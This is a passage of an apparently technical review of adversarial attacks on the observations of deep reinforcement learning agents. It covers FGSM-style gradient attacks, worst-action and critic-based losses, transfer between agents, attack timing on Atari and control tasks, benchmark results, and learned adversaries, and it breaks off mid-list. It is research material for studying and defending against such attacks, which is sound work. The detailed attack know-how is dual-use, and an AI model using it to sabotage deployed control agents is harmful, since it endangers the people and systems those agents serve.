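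In reinforcement learning, at each step t, the environment is in a state s_t and the agent receives an observation x_t, which may leave out part of the state. The agent chooses an action a_t and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to its next state. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a spaceship that learns to land. Its observations include its position and angle, its actions are to fire one of three engines or do nothing, and it earns rewards for landing in the right place.

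The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one landing or one game. The agent's policy π maps an observation x to a probability π(a | x) for each action a, or directly to a single action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1.

The value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards:

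Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for this step and s′ is the next state.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. An actor-critic agent has two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values used to train the actor. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

### What the attacker can change

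An observation attack inserts itself between the environment and the agent. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, break each step down as follows:

1. The environment, in state s_t, produces the observation x_t.
2. The attacker replaces it with x_t + δ_t, where δ_t stays within the budget.
3. The agent chooses an action a_t based on the altered observation.
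4. The environment moves from the true state s_t to the next state, according to a_t.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) builds its theory on this threat model. The attack changes what the agent observes but not the true state, so it can do harm only through the agent's actions. For example, if a false reading puts the spaceship higher than it is, the agent fires the engines too late and the ship crashes.

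The attacker has to finish each perturbation before the environment's next step, so an attack that needs only one gradient is attractive. The attacker wants the agent to get a low return, but a game or a physical robot provides no gradient of its rewards with respect to the observation, so the attacker has to substitute a loss that can be computed from the agent's own networks.

Q-values give a way to judge such a loss. At one step, a changed action a_t lowers the agent's expected return by V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t). Ignoring discounting, these reductions add up over an episode to the total expected return that the attack removes. This is because Q(s_t, a_t) equals the expected value of r_t + V(s_{t+1}), so each V cancels against the next, leaving V(s₀) minus the rewards collected. An attack that lowers expected return by 0.2 at every step lowers it by 20 over a hundred steps. Choosing the action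 with the largest reduction at each step isn't always the most damaging plan, because the action also determines which states the agent visits next.

### Treating the favourite action as correct

Huang and colleagues adapted FGSM to policies by treating the agent's favourite action a* as the correct label. Their loss is

J = −log π(a* | x + δ), where a* is the most probable action at the clean observation x,

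and the attacker takes a sign step that raises it. This is the version of FGSM that uses the predicted label, applied to actions, so it can backfire if the agent's favourite action is a mistake. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy performs well at its task and that its favourite action is the best one.

The loss works directly on policies that output probabilities, such as those trained with TRPO and A3C, two of the three algorithms that Huang and colleagues tested. The third, DQN, always picks the action with the highest Q-value. Its policy gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0, so the loss is −log 1 = 0. A tiny change to the observation doesn't alter which Q-value is highest, so the loss stays at 0. The loss jumps only where two actions tie for the highest Q-value, so its gradient is zero for almost every observation and FGSM can't use it to choose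 a perturbation.

Huang and colleagues repaired this by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

π(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b).

They used these probabilities only to compute the attack. The agent itself still picked the highest Q-value.

A softmax also makes it easy to see where a loss pushes. If t is the distribution over actions that the cross-entropy compares the policy with, then

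J = −Σ t_i log π_i and ∂J/∂Q_i = π_i − t_i.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of (1.0, 0.8, −2.0), so the softmax gives probabilities of (0.535, 0.438, 0.027). For the loss of Huang and colleagues, t is (1, 0, 0), and the derivatives with respect to the Q-values are (−0.465, 0.438, 0.027). Raising the loss therefore means pushing the first Q-value down and the other two up, with about 94% of the upward push going to the second action. Switching to that action lowers the agent's Q-value by only 0.2, compared with 3.0 for the third action.

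The scale of the rewards affects how the push is divided between the second and third actions. Dividing every reward by 10 also divides the Q-values by 10, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. But the softmax becomes (0.37, 0.36, 0.27), and the second action's share of the push falls to about 57%. Multiplying the rewards by 10 instead gives the second action nearly all of the push. An attacker could compensate by dividing the Q-values by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

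### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. An image has no worst wrong label, they point out, but an agent does have a worst action, which is the one with the lowest Q-value. They define an attack as a perturbation that makes this action a_w more probable, and their loss is

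J_w = −log π(a_w | x + δ).

The attacker now lowers the loss instead of raising it. In the three-action example, t is (0, 0, 1) and the derivatives are (0.535, 0.438, −0.973), so a step against the gradient raises the third Q-value and lowers the other two.

Whether to add or subtract the step depends on the target policy, and is easy to get wrong. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) attacks an agent that controls voltages in a power network, using a loss that measures how far the agent's policy is from a chosen target policy. The formula adds the sign of the gradient, which moves the agent away from the target. This works as an attack if the target consists of good actions, but it would protect the agent if the target were the worst action.

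Pattanaik and colleagues prove that minimising J_w gives the optimal attack. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the observation with the lowest loss also gives a_w the highest probability. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from how they define an attack. The theorem doesn't show that the attack minimises the return, or that one gradient step finds the minimum. It also assumes that the agent's Q-values are close to optimal, which, as they acknowledge, nobody has proved for deep networks in general.

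There is a further gap for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Making the worst action more probable in the softmax has no effect until its Q-value overtakes all the others. Suppose that the observation has two coordinates and the network's Q-values respond to a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) as follows:

Q₁ = 1.0, Q₂ = 0.8 + δ₁, Q₃ = −2.0 − δ₁ + 4δ₂.

The favourite-action loss gives the sign step (+ε, +ε), and the worst-action loss gives (−ε, +ε).

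| Budget ε | Loss | Q-values after the step | Action taken | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Favourite action | (1.0, 1.1, −1.1) | Second | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Worst action | (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) | First | 0 |
| 0.7 | Favourite action | (1.0, 1.5, 0.1) | Second | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | Worst action | (1.0, 0.1, 1.5) | Third | 3.0 |

With the larger budget, the worst-action loss does fifteen times as much damage. The smaller budget is not enough to make the agent choose the worst action, and the attack fails completely because it also makes the second action less likely, which is the only one it could have made the agent choose instead.

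The target action can also be chosen by predicting its consequences. Schott, Delas and colleagues describe the "enchanting attack", which uses a trained prediction model to find the action that leads to the worst future state, then runs a gradient attack on the observation to make the agent take that action.

### Searching along one gradient

Pattanaik and colleagues don't simply take a full step. They attack a double DQN, a variant that keeps a second, slowly updated copy of its network to evaluate actions, and they use this copy to check the attack before sending it:

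1. Compute the gradient of the worst-action loss at the true observation and rescale it to an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Draw several random step lengths.
3. For each length, step that far against the gradient and find the action that the agent would choose there.
4. Look up the Q-value of that action at the true observation.
5. Send the agent the candidate whose action has the lowest Q-value.

(The published pseudocode takes the budget ε as an input but never multiplies the step by it, which is presumably a slip.)

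The search needs one gradient, like FGSM, plus a forward pass for each candidate. It avoids overshooting by choosing a shorter step when the full one is harmless. It can't correct a bad direction, because all the candidates lie on the same line.

The Q-value of the new action at the true observation measures the damage, because the attack changes the observation but not the agent's state. The network's estimate at the altered observation describes a situation that the agent isn't in.

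### Cart-pole and mountain car

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks on two small control problems: cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and mountain car, where it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. They tested their gradient search, a "naive" search that tries random noise and keeps the sample whose action has the lowest Q-value, gradient descent on the worst-action loss without checking the result, and the attack of Huang and colleagues. The gradient search reduced the reward most, followed by the naive search.

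This ranking is weaker evidence for the worst-action loss than it looks, because random noise beat gradient descent, which also used that loss. Only the two best attacks checked their candidates against the Q-values, so the check may account for much of their advantage over the Huang attack.

Random search is also unusually effective on these problems because they have so few inputs. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.5 for cart-pole, with four inputs, and 0.71 for mountain car, with two. The Atari agents of Huang and colleagues take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so the typical cosine is 0.006. Random search would be much less effective on those inputs, but searching over step lengths along the gradient would still be useful.

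Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that learned Q-values with radial basis functions (RBFs) instead of a deep network. These agents withstood the attacks better, which Pattanaik and colleagues attribute to RBFs interpolating more smoothly between states. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that an RBF classifier made fewer errors under FGSM.

### Continuous actions and the critic

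A walking robot's actor outputs a vector of real numbers, such as the torque on each joint, so there is no finite set of Q-values from which to pick the worst. The term "FGSM" is also used more loosely for agents with continuous actions. The software library *RoAd-RL* (2026) limits perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm for agents with discrete actions and by the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous ones. Schott, Delas and colleagues note that many papers use the normalised gradient instead of its sign but still call the method FGSM or FGM.

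If the agent has a critic that estimates Q(x, a), the attacker can use it to find out which changes to the action would do harm. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this in an attack called FGM_QAC, which they tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With μ(x) for the actor's average action and q for the critic,

x′ = x − ε·∇ₓq(x̄, μ(x)) / ‖∇ₓq(x̄, μ(x))‖₂,

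where x̄ is a copy of the observation that the differentiation treats as a constant. The attack first runs the actor to get an action and the critic to get that action's value. It then backpropagates from the value to the action, and from the action through the actor to the observation. The result is the direction in which a change to the observation makes the actor's choice worse.

Freezing x̄ keeps the critic's own view of the situation fixed, as the threat model requires. For continuous actions, Pattanaik and colleagues had printed a gradient that lets both inputs vary:

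∂Q/∂x + (∂Q/∂μ)(∂μ/∂x).

Zhang and colleagues identified the first term as an error and removed it. That term steers the attack toward observations that the critic rates as bad situations, but the attacker needs observations that make the agent choose bad actions.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let x be the robot's distance from its goal, let the best action be equal to x, and let the critic be exact:

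q(x, a) = −5x − (a − x)².

The actor's actions are slightly too small, with μ(x) = 0.8x. At a true distance of 1 it outputs 0.8, which is worth −5.04. The derivative through the action is 0.32, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 lowers the observed distance to 0.5. The actor then outputs 0.4, which is worth −5.36 at the true distance. Adding the direct term changes the derivative to −5.08 and reverses the step. The agent now observes a distance of 1.5, which looks much worse, and outputs 1.2. In the true state that action is worth −5.04, the same as the original action, so the attack does no damage.

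The corrected attack also has a weakness. A perfect actor in this example would output μ(x) = x, the action with the highest Q-value. At that maximum, the derivative of q with respect to the action is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Trained actors are never perfect, so in practice the gradient isn't zero, but where the actor is nearly optimal, its direction comes mostly from small errors in the two networks. The attack rescales the gradient to full length, so the size of the perturbation doesn't show how weak the gradient was.

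Zhang and colleagues list other drawbacks of critic-based losses. A critic that is inaccurate or has masked gradients points the attack in the wrong direction. The agent doesn't use its critic when it acts, so an attacker who obtains a deployed agent may not find one. Some common training methods, including TRPO, learn only V and not Q. Lowering V at the altered observation has the same flaw as the direct term above, because it makes the situation look bad without regard to what the agent then does.

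A loss based on V can still work. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal summary of past frames. The attack takes a few gradient steps per frame to lower the critic's value estimate for the altered frame, and limits the perturbation to 32 directions found beforehand. At a budget of 24/255, it reduced the reward on a simulated walking task by 26.07%. DreamerV3's actor and critic take the same internal summary as input, so a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate probably affects the actor too.

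### Why a divergence needs a random start

An attacker without a critic can simply try to change the policy's output as much as possible. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues looks for the perturbation that maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(δ) = KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x + δ)).

Using the divergence between the clean and perturbed action distributions as the loss requires no labels, Q-values or worst action, and it works for both discrete and continuous actions. But the attack can't start from the clean observation, because the gradient there is zero. The divergence is never negative, and it equals zero at δ = 0 because the two distributions are identical. The clean observation is therefore a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient. The softmax formula gives the same result,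 since every derivative π_i − t_i is zero when the target t is the policy's own distribution. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem because their target puts all its weight on one action, which a softmax policy never quite does, so the derivatives aren't zero.

For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean w·x and standard deviation σ, the divergence and its gradient are

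D(δ) = (w·δ)² / (2σ²) and ∇D = (w·δ)w / σ².

The gradient is zero at δ = 0. After a small random move ξ, the gradient is (w·ξ)w/σ², which points along w or directly against it. The sign step ignores the gradient's length, so even a tiny ξ gives a full-size step. With w = (0.8, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2) and ε = 0.2, that step moves the mean action by about 0.4.

The random sign of w·ξ determines whether the action goes up or down. Both directions give the same divergence, which measures only how much the policy changes, but one can do more harm than the other. If the action steers a car along the edge of a cliff, for example, turning towards the edge is much worse than turning away from it.

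Zhang and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by adding random noise to the gradient steps. Schott, Delas and colleagues list MAD as needing one forward and one backward pass, but a one-step version can work only if the attacker first moves away from the clean observation. The same restriction applies to other smooth measures of difference, including the Bhattacharyya distance, which a more recent multi-step attack in their survey uses.

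The measured strength of MAD can therefore depend on implementation details. In the DreamerV3 experiments, MAD lowered the walking reward by only 1.84%, from 952.25 to 934.71, but the pseudocode that Wang and colleagues give starts from a perturbation of zero, where the gradient of the loss is also zero. The attacked frames differed visibly from the clean ones, so something must have moved the attack off its starting point, perhaps rounding errors or the random sampling inside DreamerV3. If the attack's initial direction came from such accidents, the result is a poor test of the loss.

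Schott, Gherbi and colleagues get a usable gradient at the clean observation another way. Their FGM_C attack draws a random target action a within 0.00005 of the actor's own output in each coordinate and takes a step that reduces the squared distance ‖μ(x) − a‖². The gradient isn't zero because a differs slightly from μ(x), and the attack rescales this gradient to full length, so the step can carry the action far past its nearby target. In effect, the attacker picks a random direction for the action and uses one gradient to find an observation that moves it that way.

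## What the attack does to trained agents

FGSM can halve a video game agent's score using pixel changes so small that rounding to 8-bit values would erase them. The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights and doesn't have to perturb every frame. Results are more mixed for agents that observe a few numbers instead of an image.

### Four Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO (which limits how far each update can change the policy) and A3C (which learns from many copies of the game in parallel). All the agents had the same small convolutional network. Its input is a stack of the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1.

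For each game and algorithm, the team trained five agents from different random starts and kept up to three of the best. Only one A3C agent for Seaquest was good enough to keep. The team then attacked the agents at every step of play and averaged the return over ten episodes.

At ε = 0.001, the return fell by half or more in many cases. Someone tampering with a camera couldn't achieve this, because rounding to 8 bits would erase the perturbation. The attack can also change the same frame differently at each of the four steps it stays in the stack, which tampering with a camera can't do. The experiment is better evidence of how sensitive these networks are than of how easily someone could attack a robot.

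With matched budgets, an ε of 0.001 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 0.168 or a total ℓ1 change of 28.2. The ℓ1 budget is enough to turn 28 black pixels white, while the ℓ2 budget is too small to turn even one fully white. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the shot. The ℓ1 attack has this advantage partly because its budget allows a larger set of perturbations. It probably also helps that in Atari games an object as important as the ball covers only a few pixels.

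DQN agents were more vulnerable than agents trained with the other two algorithms, especially to the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All three algorithms used the same network architecture, so the architecture can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a DQN agent always takes its top-rated action, so a slight change in the ranking can change its behaviour completely, whereas an agent that samples its actions still makes the right move some of the time.

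### Transfer between agents

There was reason to doubt that adversarial examples would transfer between agents, because each agent gathers its own training data by playing. Two agents can therefore learn from quite different situations, whereas image classifiers for the same task often share a training set.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of black-box attacker. One trains a substitute agent with the target's algorithm but from a different random start, and the other has to use a different algorithm. Both were less effective than an attacker with the target's own weights, and the second was the weaker of the two. It still significantly reduced the return in most games, especially at larger perturbation budgets. With the ℓ1 attack, it was nearly as effective in most cases as an attacker with the weights. In Pong, for example, a fake ball added by the ℓ1 attack would probably mislead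 any agent that has learned the game.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of perturbations computed on one DQN also affected a second DQN. They trained both networks on the same stored experience, which should make transfer easier.

On simulated walking and hopping robots, how well an attack transfers between two agents can depend heavily on which agent it was made for. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared agents for a one-legged robot called Hopper. Of the adversarial observations made for an agent trained with PPO, a successor to TRPO, 98% also worked on one trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Only 13% of those made for the A2C agent worked on the PPO agent.

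*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether MI-FGSM perturbations computed on one agent, the substitute, transfer to others. It used four agents of the Dreamer family, which includes DreamerV3, on a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.16, the other agents scored 76% to 77% below the maximum with one of the four as the substitute, and 55% to 56% below it with a different one. Attackers who can train several substitutes therefore have good reason to try more than one.

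### Noise and reused perturbations in Pong

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, studied an A3C agent that plays Pong from single 42 × 42 pixel frames. They first compared FGSM with noise that adds a random amount between 0 and β to every pixel. Noise with β = 0.02 had little effect, but β = 0.05 severely reduced the score. FGSM succeeded with perturbations as small as 0.001 to 0.005.

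The linear explanation predicts a gap of about this size. For a linear score with 1,764 Gaussian weights, the random part of the noise at β = 0.05 typically moves the score about as far as an FGSM step with ε = 0.0004. (This leaves out the noise's average effect, which is to brighten the whole picture.)

Kos and Song then tried attacking less often, with ε fixed at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between was as effective as computing one for every frame. An attacker can therefore skip 90% of the gradient computations, as long as every frame is perturbed.

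A perturbation can remain harmful for much longer than ten frames. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from a single random frame and added it to every frame of another episode played by a double DQN agent. The table gives the damage as a share of the gap between the agent's normal score and its score when it always takes the worst action.

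| Game | New perturbation at each step | One perturbation reused | One perturbation from a different game | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

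These perturbations came from an elastic-net attack rather than FGSM. The elastic-net attack searches for a small change under a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties. Reuse was less reliable with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a similar search under ℓ2 alone, which caused damage of only 0.12 in Bank Heist and 0.02 in James Bond. Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different games rely on some of the same fragile features.

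The results for DreamerV3 are more mixed. Wang and colleagues argue that its memory of earlier frames dilutes perturbations that change from frame to frame. In their tests at a budget of 24/255, a fixed pattern lowered the reward on the walking task from 952 to 731, close to the largest drop from any attack. In Pong, the fixed pattern lowered the score only from 21 to 18, while their own attack lowered it to 3.

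Kos and Song also retrained their agent on frames with random noise or FGSM perturbations. The retrained agents withstood FGSM, including at perturbation budgets larger and smaller than the one used in retraining. Kos and Song tested them only with noise and FGSM, and acknowledged that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. PGD, an attack of this kind, did succeed against image classifiers trained on FGSM examples.

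### Wrong actions that do no harm

An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but an agent can often choose a different action without losing reward. Pong's six actions have only three effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still, so a perturbation can change the chosen action without changing how the paddle moves. Even a change in movement rarely matters while the ball is far away.

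In James Bond, Korkmaz found that reusing one perturbation at every step did far more damage than tailoring a new one to each frame. The reused perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the tailored ones pushed it towards various actions. How successfully an attack changes actions is therefore a poor measure of its effect on the return.

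Few moments are decisive, so an attacker can perturb only those. Kos and Song attacked only when the agent's value estimate for the clean frame exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a high value means the agent is about to score. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which took about 125.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based their timing on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

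c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s).

Their strategically timed attack perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. For DQN agents, π is the softmax of the Q-values, as in the attack of Huang and colleagues. In one Pong game, perturbing the observation when the ball was close to the paddle made the agent move down instead of up and miss, while doing so when the ball was far away did not affect the score.

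Lin and colleagues found that, across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. They used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that pushes the agent toward its least preferred action, with changes below about 0.007 per pixel. They chose it over FGSM because defences against FGSM already existed. The 25% figure can't be assumed to hold for FGSM, although Kos and Song's Pong results suggest that good timing helps FGSM too. DQN agents were again more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN more vulnerable.

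The best time to attack is when V(s) − min_a Q(s, a) is largest, since this is the most that one wrong action can reduce the agent's expected return. Both timing rules only approximate this difference. When a winning shot in Pong has already passed the opponent, the value is high but no action can change the outcome, so Kos and Song's rule wastes perturbations there. The preference c(s) avoids this problem if the agent acts almost at random when its choice doesn't matter. A3C encourages this behaviour with a small bonus for randomness during training, but a policy trained without one may strongly prefer one action even when the choice doesn't matter.

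Lin and colleagues also introduced the enchanting attack, which steers an agent towards a chosen state. It sampled 2,000 possible action sequences, made the agent take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the new state. In three of the five games, it brought agents to randomly chosen targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

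### Errors that carry over

A classifier labels each test image separately, so an attack that fools it on 5% of them does not affect the other 95%. An agent's mistakes, however, affect everything that follows. If an attack has a 5% chance of causing a fatal mistake at each step, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 steps.

*ARB4WM* measured how damage depends on timing in four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. Zhang and colleagues used five losses, each with both FGSM and ten-step PGD. The table shows results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents overall. Scores are averages over budgets from 0 to 0.12, and a perfect agent would score 1.

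| Frames attacked | Gradient attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Attacking every second frame still did substantial damage, but attacking every fourth or sixth frame did little more damage than noise, much like the attacks on every tenth frame in Pong. The clean frames in between seem to give the agent enough information to recover.

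Attacks on the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks on the second half with the same number of perturbed frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to false information that stays in the agent's memory after the attack stops. But the attack can also leave the simulated body in a bad position. A walker that has fallen by the middle of the episode has to get up again, even if its memory is accurate. Clearing the agent's memory when the attack ends would help to separate the two explanations.

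These results also cast doubt on how much memory protects an agent. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary full-pixel PGD reduced DreamerV3's walking reward by only 12.6%. But Zhang and colleagues found much larger losses in related agents at comparable budgets, so differences between the attacks or the trained agents may matter more than memory.

### Agents with only a few inputs

Many control agents receive only a short list of measurements, so fewer small changes can add up. For an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs, a sign step moves a linear score with Gaussian weights about 134 times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size does. The ratio is 4.0 for 25 inputs and 2.3 for eight.

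The *RoAd-RL* benchmark of June 2026 covers two tasks of this kind, LunarLander with eight inputs and a motorway driving task with 25. It trains three agents for each task, using DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. It tests each agent under four attack settings (FGSM, PGD, a sparse attack called JSMA, and no attack) and eight defence settings, including no defence, for a total of 192 configurations. Each configuration runs for 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

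The benchmark averages the return over the budgets, as the area under the curve of return against ε, and divides it by the average without an attack. A score of 1 means that the attack did no damage. Without a defence, the scores were:

| Task | Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
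| Driving | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Driving | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Driving | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The averages include small budgets and the case with no perturbation, so they understate the damage at the largest budget. If the DQN agent's return under FGSM fell linearly from its clean value as the budget grew, an average of 0.793 would mean 0.59 at ε = 0.05. Even that loss is modest compared with the Atari results, where a budget of 0.001 often halved the return, although a change of 0.05 in a spaceship's speed isn't directly comparable to a change in a pixel.

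FGSM may have beaten PGD against the DQN agent because PGD's settings made its perturbations smaller. The benchmark's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10. Starting from the clean observation, it reaches the edge of the norm ball only if the gradient's sign never changes, and one step in the opposite direction leaves that input at 0.8ε. *ARB4WM* uses the same step size. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses ten steps of 2ε/10, which can cross the whole ball, and repeats its main comparison with five random starts because a single start can miss the worst case.

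The SAC agent shows the opposite pattern, losing 3% under FGSM and 41% under PGD. *RoAd-RL* attributes SAC's weakness under PGD to smooth actor-critic policies, which give an iterative attack useful gradients. Another possible explanation is that the loss measures how far the action moves from its clean value. That loss has zero gradient at the clean observation, so FGSM would barely change the observation, while PGD with a random start would still work. The attacks on SAC also use an ℓ2 limit instead of the ℓ∞ limit used for the other two agents, so SAC's results aren't comparable with theirs at the same ε.

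PPO scores above 1 in LunarLander because small disturbances sometimes improved its poor policy by accident, not because it is robust. Its best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. In the driving task, PPO scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that badly damage the SAC agent. The simplest explanation is that this PPO agent acts the same way whatever it observes, so no observation attack could affect it.

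Some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered the DQN lander's score under FGSM from 0.793 to −2.018. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence in LunarLander, raising SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But the attacks in *RoAd-RL* target only the agent, not the defence. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks through image compression and filtering, those defences recovered less of the lost performance.

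### One step against ten on Atari

FGSM sometimes matches or beats PGD on Atari as well. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attacked A2C agents with budgets from 0.006 to 0.014. With a loss based on the agent's critic, the average scores were:

| Game | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 13,564 | 168 | 437 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 |
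| Space Invaders | 634 | 150 | 148 |
| Beam Rider | 15,222 | 208 | 248 |

One FGSM step already removes most of the score, and in Pong the agent loses every point, so a stronger attack can do little more damage. PGD also maximises the loss at each frame rather than the damage to the return, so even when it finds a higher loss than FGSM, the resulting action may be less harmful.

*PGN* (2023) reports the opposite ranking in three of its four games. In Qbert, for example, the score fell from 5,460 to 225 under FGSM and to 35 under PGD. But PGD's perturbations were also larger in all three games. Based on the reported signal-to-noise ratios, the typical pixel change in Qbert was about 22% of the full range for FGSM and 35% for PGD. PGD's perturbations could hardly be larger under a shared ℓ∞ budget, because FGSM already moves nearly every pixel as far as the budget allows.

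## The one-step attack as a baseline for attacks on observations

FGSM and PGD both raise a loss at the current step, but an attacker who wants an agent to fail cares about the return over the whole episode. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that don't plan ahead "myopic", and other researchers call them greedy. Researchers have since trained attackers that plan ahead, and FGSM is now mainly a baseline for them.

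### A two-step example

Suppose a robot has to cross a building site and can take a road, a detour or a narrow ledge. An attacker can perturb the robot's observation twice, once when it chooses a route and once on the way. The perturbation budget is large enough to make the robot choose any of the three routes.

| Route | Return if the attack stops after the first step | Return after the worst second perturbation |
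|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 7 | 6 |
| Ledge | 9 | 0 |

Without an attack, the robot takes the road. A greedy attacker who compares Q-values sends it on the detour, where it loses 3 points immediately and 1 more on the second step. An attacker who plans ahead sends it onto the ledge. The robot loses only 1 point at first, because it can walk the ledge safely if its observations are unperturbed, but a second perturbation then makes it fall.

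FGSM with the favourite-action loss makes the agent less likely to choose the road, but it doesn't compare the routes, so which one replaces the road depends on how the network happens to respond. Sun, Zheng and colleagues sort existing hand-designed attacks into four types and prove that each type can fail to find the strongest attack in some environments.

### The best attack is itself a learning problem

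A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards R and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, by Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues, adds an attacker to this model and calls the result a state-adversarial MDP. In each state s, the attacker may show the agent any observation from a set B(s), such as the norm ball around s. The attacker chooses the observation with a function ν, and the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). FGSM is one possible ν, since its perturbation depends only on the current observation and the agent's frozen network.

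For a fixed policy, the lowest value that any such attacker can force satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, because the attacker changes only what the agent observes. The term Ṽ(s′) accounts for the attacker's future gains. In the robot example, the second-step values are 10, 6 and 0, so the minimum at the start is 0 and the attacker chooses the ledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the true Ṽ from any initial guess.

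This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the attacker as the learner. The attacker's action is the observation ŝ, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and the agent becomes part of the environment.

FGSM is one of the attackers the equation permits, so the expected return under FGSM is at least as high as the expected return under the best attack with the same budget. If the agent has no memory, an attacker who sees the full state gains nothing from remembering earlier steps, because the minimum in the equation depends only on the current state.

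### SA-RL: learning the perturbation itself

Zhang, Chen and two of their co-authors turned the theory into an attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). Later papers call it SA-RL. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the agent and treat it, together with the environment, as a black box.
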